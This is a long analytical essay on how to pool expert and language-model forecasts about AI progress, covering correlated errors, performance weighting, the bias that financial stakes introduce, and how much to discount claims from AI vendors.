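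Extremizing is justified when experts have different evidence. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two experts each find evidence that raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If their evidence is unrelated, someone who saw all of it would multiply the two odds and get 16 to 1, or 0.94. But the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 0.80. McAndrew and colleagues describe a general proof of this effect, which shows that an average of calibrated forecast distributions is too spread out. The forecasting website Metaculus has used an algorithm that extremizes and gives more weight to people with good records, according to *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*.

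But if both experts read the same report, 0.80 was already right and extremizing would make it worse. Extremizing also does harm when the experts are overconfident. The right power depends on how much information the experts share, which can't be worked out from the forecasts alone.

### Weighting experts by their record

The methods described so far give every expert equal weight. The best-known alternative is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed around 1990. Organizers first ask the experts seed questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the organizers do or soon will. For each question, every expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for the true value. If an expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above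 the 95th.

The calibration score measures how plausible it is that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by as much as the real expert did. With *N* seed questions, it comes from the statistic

2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* are the ideal shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and *sᵢ* the actual ones. A larger value means a worse fit. The informativeness score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is

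calibration × informativeness

or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

Confident experts who are often wrong lose nearly all their influence under this weighting. In an example with ten seed questions, expert A's ranges miss two of the true values, one on each side, and the other eight fall evenly around the medians. Expert B's ranges miss six, three on each side. The statistic is 0.9 for A and 15.0 for B. Under a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, these give calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.002. Even if B's narrow ranges were three times as informative as A's, A would get about 150 times B's weight.

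Poorly calibrated experts are common. In 49 studies from 2006 to 2019, on subjects such as volcanoes and antibiotic resistance, only 140 of 530 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, though most studies had one or two who did.

These weights naturally do well on the questions used to set them. Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which analysts set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the pool on the rest. In 2017 Cooke and Abigail Colson did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. The weighted pool had a higher combined score than an equal-weight pool in 26 of them. It scored higher because its ranges were about twice as informative, but its calibration on the held-out questions was worse. AI forecasters have often been surprised, and someone who mainly wants to avoid that might reasonably prefer equal weights.

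The studies typically had only 10 to 15 seed questions, so an expert can get a high weight by luck. The model also scores each expert separately, so two people with good records and the same blind spot can both get a high weight.

Good seed questions about AI are particularly hard to find. A panelist who follows the field has probably seen the published test results or can quickly look them up. Vendors hold many of the unpublished results, so a panel would need their help to write the questions, and any vendor staff on the panel might already know the answers. An outside evaluator could withhold a new score for a few weeks while the panel forecasts it. That would test knowledge of current models, but it is unclear how much it would show about the quality of a person's forecasts for 2040. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also lists the difficulty of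 getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as an obstacle to modelling AI risks.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) weighted people by other signs of quality, such as reasoning, engagement and openness to changing their minds. Most of the methods beat the simple mean or median, but most also performed very similarly to one another.

*A many-designs study of 516 algorithms* (König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test and gives less reason for optimism. In it, 129 research teams submitted algorithms for pooling forecasts about economics, politics, climate and sports. The study tested all 516 under the same conditions over six months, on forecasts from 1,182 people. The share that significantly beat the mean and median varied by field, and the largest gains were in politics and climate. Better algorithms were also more likely to stay ahead in those two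 fields than in economics and sports. The teams were overconfident about both their own algorithms and other teams'. They expected various design features to predict accuracy, but only the use of past outcomes did, and only in politics and climate. Algorithms with this feature typically used past outcomes to work out how wrong each forecaster had been.

AI progress was not one of the four fields, and nobody knows which of them it most resembles. An AI panel should start with a simple rule for combining forecasts, announce it before the answers come in, and publish the individual forecasts so that others can pool them differently. There are hundreds of possible rules, so an organizer who picks one afterwards can always find one that would have worked. The panel can add weights based on past accuracy once enough questions have resolved.

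### What shared errors cost

Every pooling rule depends on mistakes that partly cancel. Suppose *n* judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error has variance *s*², so *s* is the typical size of one judge's error, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *r*. The variance of their sum has *n* terms of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

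*s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

This can also be written as

*rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*

The first term is the part of the error that the judges share. Adding judges reduces only the second term.

With unrelated errors, *n* judges would bring the variance down to *s*²/*n*. The effective number of judges is the number of unrelated judges who would do as well as the actual panel:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

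For twenty judges with *r* = 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about three. It cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many judges join. The table includes a panel of 339, the number of experts in LEAP.

| Number of judges | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 339 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much information sources can provide when their errors are correlated and normally distributed, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Correlations between human forecasters' errors typically range from 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research cited in Spiro (2026), *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. If the correlations between LEAP's experts are within that range, all 339 experts together are worth between three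 and ten independent ones. Testing whether they are would take many resolved questions. Large panels still have other uses, such as comparing economists with computer scientists.

The effective number of judges is also exactly the right power for extremizing if the event starts with even odds, each expert's forecast is calibrated, and the errors in their evidence are normally distributed with equal correlations. For three experts with *r* = 0.5, that power is 1.5. If their errors were uncorrelated, the power would be 3, and the forecasts of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 would pool to 0.99. If they shared almost all their errors, the power would be close to 1 and the pooled forecast would stay near 0.81. The amount of shared error can therefore matter more than the choice between mean and median.

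Shared errors also affect whom a panel should recruit next. The average of twenty judges' estimates has a variance of 0.335*s*² when *r* = 0.3, and adding more judges like them could never bring it below 0.30*s*². Adding one judge whose errors are unrelated to theirs would reduce it to 0.25*s*² if that judge's estimate got a quarter of the weight, but only to 0.31*s*² if all 21 estimates were weighted equally.

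### Having no stake and making different mistakes

A panel can be independent in two ways: its members can have no stake in the answer (independence of interest), and their errors can be uncorrelated (independence of error). Publicity for independent panels usually refers to independence of interest, but the gain from pooling judgements comes from independence of error.

Suppose two academics with no financial ties to AI companies both rely on one vendor's announcement. The announcement justifies raising the odds of some breakthrough from even to 4 to 1, and each academic also has a little separate private evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, so each reports 6 to 1. Counting the announcement once gives 4 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Treating the two reports as independent counts it twice and gives 36 to 1, or 0.97. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses how a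 decision maker should combine the judgements of experts who share information. To correct for the overlap, the organizers have to know what each expert read. If the vendor exaggerated, both academics are wrong in the same direction, and the vendor's financial interest has influenced the panel even though none of its staff are on it.

Something like this happened with LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Those who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, within "a year or year and a half". It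 turned out to be the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that these panelists treated the remark as strong, concrete evidence. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored it or dismissed corporate pronouncements.

If fifty panelists cite the same remark by Hassabis, the panel still has only one piece of evidence from him. The panel's median does not show how much it depends on that remark.

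The panelists who took Hassabis's remark seriously were closer to the truth than those who dismissed it, although a different company solved the problem, about two months after his year and a half had run out. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, having checked it in the proof language Lean. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the solution as a case in which the equations break down, involving a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out. Metz's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours.

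The low forecasts also had shared foundations. Many of their authors pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That argument came from no vendor, and it misled people with no stake at all. (Many also cited the long wait before a prize, which concerns how the question resolves and may still prove right.)

LEAP's organizers could use panelists' written explanations to count how many rely on the same source, and publish the median with and without those panelists' forecasts. This would identify only some of the panelists who share a source, because they may not always know where their views came from.

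Employees of rival labs are the opposite case, because they have stakes but may make different mistakes. Suppose two employees are asked which of their companies has the better model, and each leans toward their own. Averaging their judgements cancels these biases if they are about equal. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions make *r* negative. With *r* = −0.5, the mean of two judges has variance *s*²(1 − 0.5)/2, or *s*²/4, the same as the mean of four judges with unrelated errors.

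The two companies' biases may not cancel out when the question is how fast AI as a whole is advancing. Both may gain from a high answer, and the average of two exaggerated estimates is still too high. Staff at rival labs also read the same papers and sometimes move between labs, so they may share the same errors. A panel of rivals is therefore better suited to comparing companies than to judging the overall pace.

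The arithmetic about the newcomer also applies to vendors' staff. Suppose the twenty outsiders are unbiased and the newcomer is an insider whose estimates are too high by *b* on average. At a quarter of the weight, the insider's bias adds *b*²/16 to the pool's expected squared error, but including the insider otherwise reduces that error by about 0.084*s*², where *s* is the typical size of one judge's error. The insider therefore improves the result as long as *b* is less than about 1.16*s*. This is a problem for Q16's rule against vendors' employees if insiders' errors really are unrelated to outsiders'. The calculation doesn't estimate how large insiders' bias is.

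### Language models as panelists

Language models would be convenient panelists because they answer in minutes and don't drop out after the first wave. They can also be accurate. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published by Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, reports that a forecasting system built on such models took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament on current events, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. Astral Codex Ten judges the best people and the best systems too close to tell apart. However, many questions about AI are both long-term and truly strange, and the post notes that there is much less evidence about either kind of question.

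Models without special tools have done much worse. Douven gave 15 models, old and new, prediction-market questions and told them not to search the internet. On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, their mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 every time. The older questions made the newer models look better than they were, because some of the answers may have been in their training data. The Brier score of the five small models' mean forecast was 36% higher than that of the ten larger ones on the original set of 208 questions, but only 9% higher on the 94 later ones. A model's forecasting record should therefore include only questions that resolved after its training ended.

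AI models tend to make similar errors. Spiro asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Part of the correlation comes from how Spiro measures error, which is the stated probability minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who always answered close to 0.5 for unrelated reasons would have almost identical errors. The correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors comes from other research, so the real difference between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

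*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same pattern on a different task. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while equally accurate independent judges would almost always have been right.

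Human annotators did better on this measure, with effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of items. But the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct. This biases the comparison in favour of the human judges.

Shared training data is one likely cause of the models' common errors. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. If that continues, individual panelists will become more accurate as models improve, but adding another model will improve the panel's combined judgement less.

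Careful weighting may recover some of the loss. Douven fitted weights to 160 older questions, and on the clean questions this weighting scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the mean. The weighted forecast was still only slightly better than answering 0.5 every time. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from the rest, almost regardless of individual accuracy. Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the pooled forecast. Kohli gave established weighting methods the correct answers, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Discussion may help when the models differ. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different models improved their forecasts after reviewing one another's, but copies of the same model did not.

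Even an all-human panel could pick up the models' errors if its members consult the same few chatbots. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts had moved toward the forecasts the models later produced, but movement toward the truth explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so the forecasters had little reason to copy them, whereas people on an AI panel in late 2026 have much better models to consult.

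A model has no financial stake of its own, but the company that trained it may be one of those under assessment. A vendor could unintentionally bias its model's forecasts in favour of its own products, for example by training the model on company announcements. It can also replace the model behind a service between two waves of a survey, which changes the panel's membership even if the service keeps its name. None of these studies compared a model's forecasts about its own maker with its forecasts about rivals. Researchers could easily do this by putting the same questions about every company to every company's model and checking whether each model's forecasts favour its maker. The test would not reveal a bias that all the models share, such as general optimism about AI. For now, a panel that wants to use models would do better to publish their pooled forecast next to the human one than to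 count each model as a panel member.

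## What a stake in the answer does to a judgement

Adding an AI company's employee to a panel of outsiders helps only if the employee's bias is small enough, and the arithmetic of pooling can't show how large it is. The size of the bias depends on how a stake affects people's judgement. A stake is anything a person or organization gains or loses depending on which answer is believed. Money is the obvious example, but a professor who has argued for years that language models are about to stop improving has a stake too.

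Gaining from what people believe is different from gaining from what is true. An employee who plans to sell shares next month gains if buyers think progress is fast, even if they are wrong. One who can't sell for ten years depends far more on the company's eventual worth, and so has good reason to want an accurate forecast, at least in private.

### Three routes to a slanted answer

The crudest route is deliberate misreporting. An expert thinks an event has a 60% chance and says 75%.

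In motivated reasoning, the expert sincerely believes the 75% figure, but wanting it to be true has affected how they weighed the evidence. They might accept a favourable test result at once but spend an afternoon looking for flaws in an unfavourable one.

People who expect fast progress are more likely to join AI companies, and this selection would raise the average staff forecast even if the jobs changed nobody's views. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers give some breakthrough a 70% chance and the other half give it 30%. If AI companies hire 100 of them, 80 from the optimistic half, the average forecast is 62% inside the companies and about 49% outside. The average for the whole field is 50%, so a panel that excludes company staff is also a slightly skewed sample.

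An expert who exaggerates on purpose may stop if the organizers keep answers confidential and pay for accuracy. Those measures help much less with motivated reasoning, because the expert already believes the biased forecast is accurate. They do nothing about selection, though it may not need correcting if the people who joined AI companies early because they expected fast progress were right.

### How far a calculating forecaster would exaggerate

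Deliberate misreporting is the only one of these that follows from a formula. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. The forecaster pays a penalty of *w* dollars times the Brier score, and gains *k* dollars per unit of reported probability, so moving the report from 0 to 1 is worth *k*. Using the expected Brier score given earlier, the forecaster can expect to earn

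*kr* − *w*[(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]

Raising *r* slightly brings in *k* per unit and costs 2*w*(*r* − *p*) per unit. The best report is the one at which these are equal:

*r* = *p* + *k*/(2*w*)

If the sum is above 1, the best report is 1. If *k* is negative and the sum is below 0, the best report is 0.

With *w* = $100 and *k* = $20, the report is 20/200, or 10 percentage points, too high. A forecaster who believes 0.60 reports 0.70, which adds $1 to the expected penalty but earns an extra $2. Even a tiny stake makes some exaggeration profitable, because the squared penalty rises very little near the honest answer.

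The amount of exaggeration doesn't depend on what the forecaster believes, until the report reaches the limit. Forecasters who believe 0.90 and 0.99 both report 1, so readers can't tell them apart.

Delay makes the problem worse. If the question resolves in 14 years and the forecaster discounts future money at 10% a year, a $100 penalty is worth only about $26 today. If the gain still comes immediately, the exaggeration grows from 10 points to 38. Accuracy rewards are therefore weakest on long-range questions, such as when AGI will arrive.

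Equity in an AI company can be worth more than a panel pays. LEAP's fee for experts works out at about $167 per survey, plus prizes for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* puts the value of top AI companies at $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. Most employees own only a small part of that, but a 0.1% rise in the share price adds $1,000 to a $1 million holding.

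But one anonymous answer among hundreds will hardly move a share price. In a panel of 339, changing one answer moves the mean by 1/339 of that change. An employee with $1 million in shares would have a *k* of $20 only if moving the panel's mean from 0 to 1 raised the share price by about 0.7%. That might be realistic for a few questions that investors care about. If the panel publishes a median instead, one person's exaggeration often won't move it.

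A chief executive who owns $1 billion in shares, by contrast, gains $1 million from a public remark that raises the price by 0.1%, and no organizer penalizes the executive for being wrong. With *w* close to zero, the formula gives a report of 1 whatever the executive believes.

Real executives don't all behave like this. Murphy and colleagues collect public predictions by the heads of AI companies. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That August, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said AGI might come in five to ten years. If both had been maximizing the share price without constraint, Hassabis would hardly have named the later date. Reputation, conscience and legal liability probably all discourage exaggeration, though nobody knows by how much.

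The sign of *k* can also change with the audience, because a company may want investors to expect rapid progress and regulators to expect nothing dangerous. An interested source may therefore understate progress as well as exaggerate it.

### Auditors, drug trials and advisory committees

Some of the best evidence that pay affects what experts report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with high pollution potential there must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each normally chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

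Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, including 73% with readings just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. Independent engineers then measured the same pollutant in the same places and found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% just below it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant complying.

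The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen half of the plants and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees an audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. False reports of compliance were about 80% less common than under the usual system. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn how much they polluted.

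Fifteen of the 34 audit firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the other, so the result can't be due to more honest firms choosing to join the reformed system. This makes the study unusually good evidence of how a stake affects judgement, since most other studies compare different people.

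The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ending the plants' control over auditors' pay, because the researchers changed four things together. One was the fee, which rose to 45,000 rupees from a usual price of about 24,000. The usual price was too low to cover proper measurements, so many auditors had probably never taken them. Some false reporting also continued after the reform. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

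Duflo and colleagues mention Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore's argument that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that had been the main problem in Gujarat, paying the same firms differently would probably have achieved much less, so most of the false reports look deliberate. But there is much more room for sincere bias in a forecast for 2040, because nobody can check it within a couple of weeks, as an engineer can with a pollution reading.

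Credit ratings offer a smaller piece of evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

Medicine has the largest body of evidence. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed studies comparing manufacturer-funded drug and device research with research funded by others. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review covered 75 such studies and more than 8,000 trials. Company-sponsored work was 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Its conclusions were also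 17% less likely to agree with its results, though only six papers had looked at this.

Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks for bias in a trial's methods could not explain the difference. It may come from choices those checks don't cover, such as which treatment to compare the drug with, or which trials to publish. Some of it may not be bias, because a company has good reason to test drugs it already expects to work. How much sponsorship changes the measured size of a drug's effect is less clear. Global Family Doctor's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that nineteen papers examined this, but their results were too varied to combine.

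More recent figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. They also favoured the sponsor in 93% of trials with only company analysts and 87% of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. An outside analyst can do little about a comparison that the company chose before the trial began.

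At least one study found that company-sponsored research gave lower estimates of drugs' benefits than other research did, the opposite of what a financial stake would suggest. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of drugs that lower cholesterol. The company-sponsored studies still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), although that difference was of borderline statistical significance. A possible explanation for the lower estimates is that a company loses money if misleading animal studies lead it to pay for expensive human trials. An AI company similarly needs accurate tests of its own models to decide what to train next, so its internal measurements may be much more reliable than its press releases.

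Experts who vote on drugs are closer to a forecasting panel. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 1,379 members of committees that advised the US Food and Drug Administration on drugs between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members without ties. If members without ties were evenly split, those with ties only to the sponsor would have a 60% chance of voting in its favour. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds, or an 83% chance on the same assumption.

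Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear bias (odds ratio 1.16, well within chance). Their competing interests may have offset each other, or perhaps companies compete to hire the most respected scientists, who vote more independently. Pham-Kanter's study can't separate the effect of a tie from the reasons for it, because a scientist who already admires a company's drugs is more likely to accept a seat on its advisory board.

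Telling people about a conflict of interest does not necessarily help them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar seen briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar close up suggested a figure to them. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates and the volunteers didn't know, they suggested about $20. When the volunteers did know, the advisers suggested about $24.

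Once the volunteers knew about the conflict, they discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and their estimates got worse. Advisers may have raised their figures because they expected the discount, or they may have felt freer to exaggerate because the volunteers had been warned. The volunteers and advisers were strangers playing a short game, so advisers had no reputation to protect. A company that makes claims every month has more reputation to lose, but its readers still have to work out how much to discount those claims.

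### Whether AI companies' employees forecast differently

LEAP tests this more directly by putting the same questions to AI company employees and to experts elsewhere. Murphy and colleagues took 68 forecasts with a clear link to the pace of progress and compared LEAP's four groups of experts in pairs. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The comparisons overlap because the same people answered many of the questions, so 32 may not be meaningfully more than 20. Murphy and colleagues say this raises doubts about the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic about fast progress.

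This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only 20 of the 76 industry employees worked at one of the five leading companies listed earlier. Others came from smaller AI firms, or were people LEAP had found through their academic papers who were then counted as industry employees because of their current jobs.

Suppose the 20 gave forecasts 15 points higher than everyone else's on average, and the other 56 were no different from outsiders. The industry average would be only about 4 points higher. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points, comparing all 76 industry experts with another group of 76 would detect that difference only about one time in six. Comparing the 20 directly with the 263 experts outside industry would detect their difference about three times in four. LEAP's organizers could publish that comparison, which would give much better evidence about the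 companies that matter most.

The LEAP paper gives forecasts by group and quotes panelists without naming them, so an employer can't tell what a particular employee predicted. The organizers can, since they score the forecasts. An employee therefore has little to gain by misreporting, which makes the results better evidence about motivated reasoning and selection than about deliberate misreporting.

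Even if the groups really agree, they could all be biased, since outsiders rely on companies' announcements too. Insiders may also know about disappointing results that lower their forecasts about as much as their enthusiasm raises them.

A separate survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did find a gap between economists and "AI experts". The survey asked what would happen to the US economy if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. But the AI experts were 27 industry employees and 25 policy researchers, so nearly half did not work for AI companies. The general public also gave a higher figure than the economists, at 4.5%. Economists seem to differ from most other people about growth, probably more because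 of their training than because of anyone's financial stake. All the groups, including the AI experts, thought this scenario the least likely of the three they were given.

Chief executives' public statements may still be slanted. The company employees on LEAP's panel answered without being named, on questions with fixed rules, for organizers who reward accuracy. An executive usually speaks under their own name to investors, customers and possible recruits, often in terms too vague to score, and owns far more of the company. Selection is probably stronger among executives too, because few people start an AI company without expecting AI to matter a great deal.

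The gap between executives and the panel doesn't prove bias either, because the panel could be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that over the previous 18 months company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while AI experts underestimated progress.

A good test would compare people with themselves, as the Gujarat study did. Researchers would ask executives in private the same questions they answer on stage, offer a large reward for accuracy, and compare the two sets of answers. Any difference would measure deliberate misreporting, but not motivated reasoning or selection, which affect both sets.

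### Stakes outside the companies

People who don't work for AI companies have stakes of their own.

| Who | What they may gain or lose | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers | Grants and students, which follow interest in the field | Faster progress, unless their own work depends on a rival approach |
| AI safety researchers and advocates | Funding and political attention | Faster progress and greater danger |
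| Anyone with a published forecast | Reputation | Toward the published forecast |
| Professionals whose work AI might replace | Income and status | Slower progress in their own field |
| Investors in a rival company | Money | Against the company under assessment |

LEAP has examples of several of these. Its funders include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also funds a lot of AI safety research. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented among its respondents, although correcting for this barely changed the results. Murphy and colleagues also warn that people may use surveys like theirs to express preferences instead of beliefs. Someone who wants stricter AI laws has a stake in an alarming forecast, as a shareholder does in an exciting one.

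Good Judgment says the answer is "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". That may well be right, but it is also the answer that best suits a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. One LEAP panelist, a mathematician, wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative mathematics "at all". The panelist had real expertise, but was also judging whether a machine could do the most admired part of their own job.

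Such stakes do not necessarily decide what people say. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, made superforecasters famous, has reported that superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. A finding that progress beat almost everyone's expectations suits that position, but Todd also reports that the specific numbers in the 2025 article were too low.

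Stakes also vary widely in size. A retired computer scientist might have no grants, consulting work or published predictions, but have a $500,000 pension in a broad share index. If AI companies make up a tenth of the index, the scientist has $50,000 in them, a twentieth of the stake of the employee with $1 million in shares. If the employee's stake is reason enough to exaggerate by 10 points, the pension is reason enough to exaggerate by half a point, which is small enough to ignore in practice.

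A panel could find experts like this, but they may still want their old field to have been important or their old opinions to have been right. The larger difficulty is that they probably know little about unreleased AI models. People usually learn about these models by working for the company developing them, advising it or testing its systems under an agreement with it, and each of those creates a stake.

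## How much a claim from an interested source should move a reader

Even a panel that excludes vendors' staff relies on vendors' claims for some of its evidence, especially about unreleased models. Ignoring these claims would waste information, but taking them at face value would bring the vendors' bias into the panel's answers. The panel therefore needs to discount the claims, which means letting them move its estimate less because of who made them. It can use probability theory to work out how large the discount should be, but the calculation requires a few numbers about the source that can be hard to get.

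### What an announcement is worth

A claim is evidence only to the extent that its source would be more likely to make it if it were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the probability if it were false. A reader multiplies their prior odds on the claim by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose a reader gives a 0.20 probability that a vendor's new model can keep a small company's accounts for a month without help. The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The reader thinks the vendor would announce this ability with probability 0.95 if the model had it and 0.40 if it didn't. The 0.40 need not involve lying, because a vendor might sincerely announce the ability after one lucky demonstration. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, so an announcement raises the odds to

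0.25 × 0.95/0.40 ≈ 0.59

which is a probability of about 0.37. If the vendor stays silent, the ratio is 0.05/0.60, and the probability falls to about 0.02.

If capable models pass an outside test 90% of the time and incapable ones pass it 10% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. It would raise the reader's original probability of 0.20 to about 0.69. Between two and three unrelated announcements of this kind would move the reader as far as one such pass.

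The table keeps the 0.95 fixed and varies the vendor's chance of announcing an ability that the model lacks.

| Chance of announcing if false | Belief after an announcement | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A stake matters mainly because it makes a vendor more likely to claim an ability its system lacks. If the vendor would announce the ability just as often whether or not the system had it, the announcement is no evidence that the system has it.

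In the original example, the vendor makes an announcement with probability 0.51 and stays silent with probability 0.49. The two resulting beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, average 0.20. This average has to equal the reader's starting belief, because a reader who expects to become more confident should already be more confident. Someone whose estimate of AI progress rises with every announcement and never falls between announcements is therefore making a mistake. But silence counts as evidence only once an announcement would have been due.

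With these numbers, a person checking the vendor's old announcements would find that about 63% of them were false (0.32/0.51). Finding the 0.40 would also require a count of the abilities that the vendor's models lacked and that the vendor did not claim, which outsiders seldom have. Even without that count, the 63% implies a 37% chance that a new announcement is true, provided the new claim is about as plausible beforehand as the old ones were.

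### When nobody can check

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Crawford and Sobel set out the standard theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an informed sender whose interests partly conflict with the listener's reveals only a range that contains the truth.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Wolitzky, 2024), presents a simple version. As a numerical example, suppose a model's success rate at office work is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The vendor knows the rate and wants readers to believe a figure 10 points higher. Readers want to know the true rate, and they are aware of the vendor's 10-point bias.

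The vendor can't credibly give an exact figure, because it wants readers to believe a rate 10 points above the true one. If readers believed its figure, it would add 10 points. If they subtracted 10, it would add 20, and so on. But the vendor can credibly say "low" for rates below 30% and "high" for rates above. Readers then guess the middle of the range, which is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high". At a true rate of exactly 30%, the vendor would like them to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either guess. At any lower rate it prefers that they guess 15%, and at any higher rate 65%, so it has no reason to lie.

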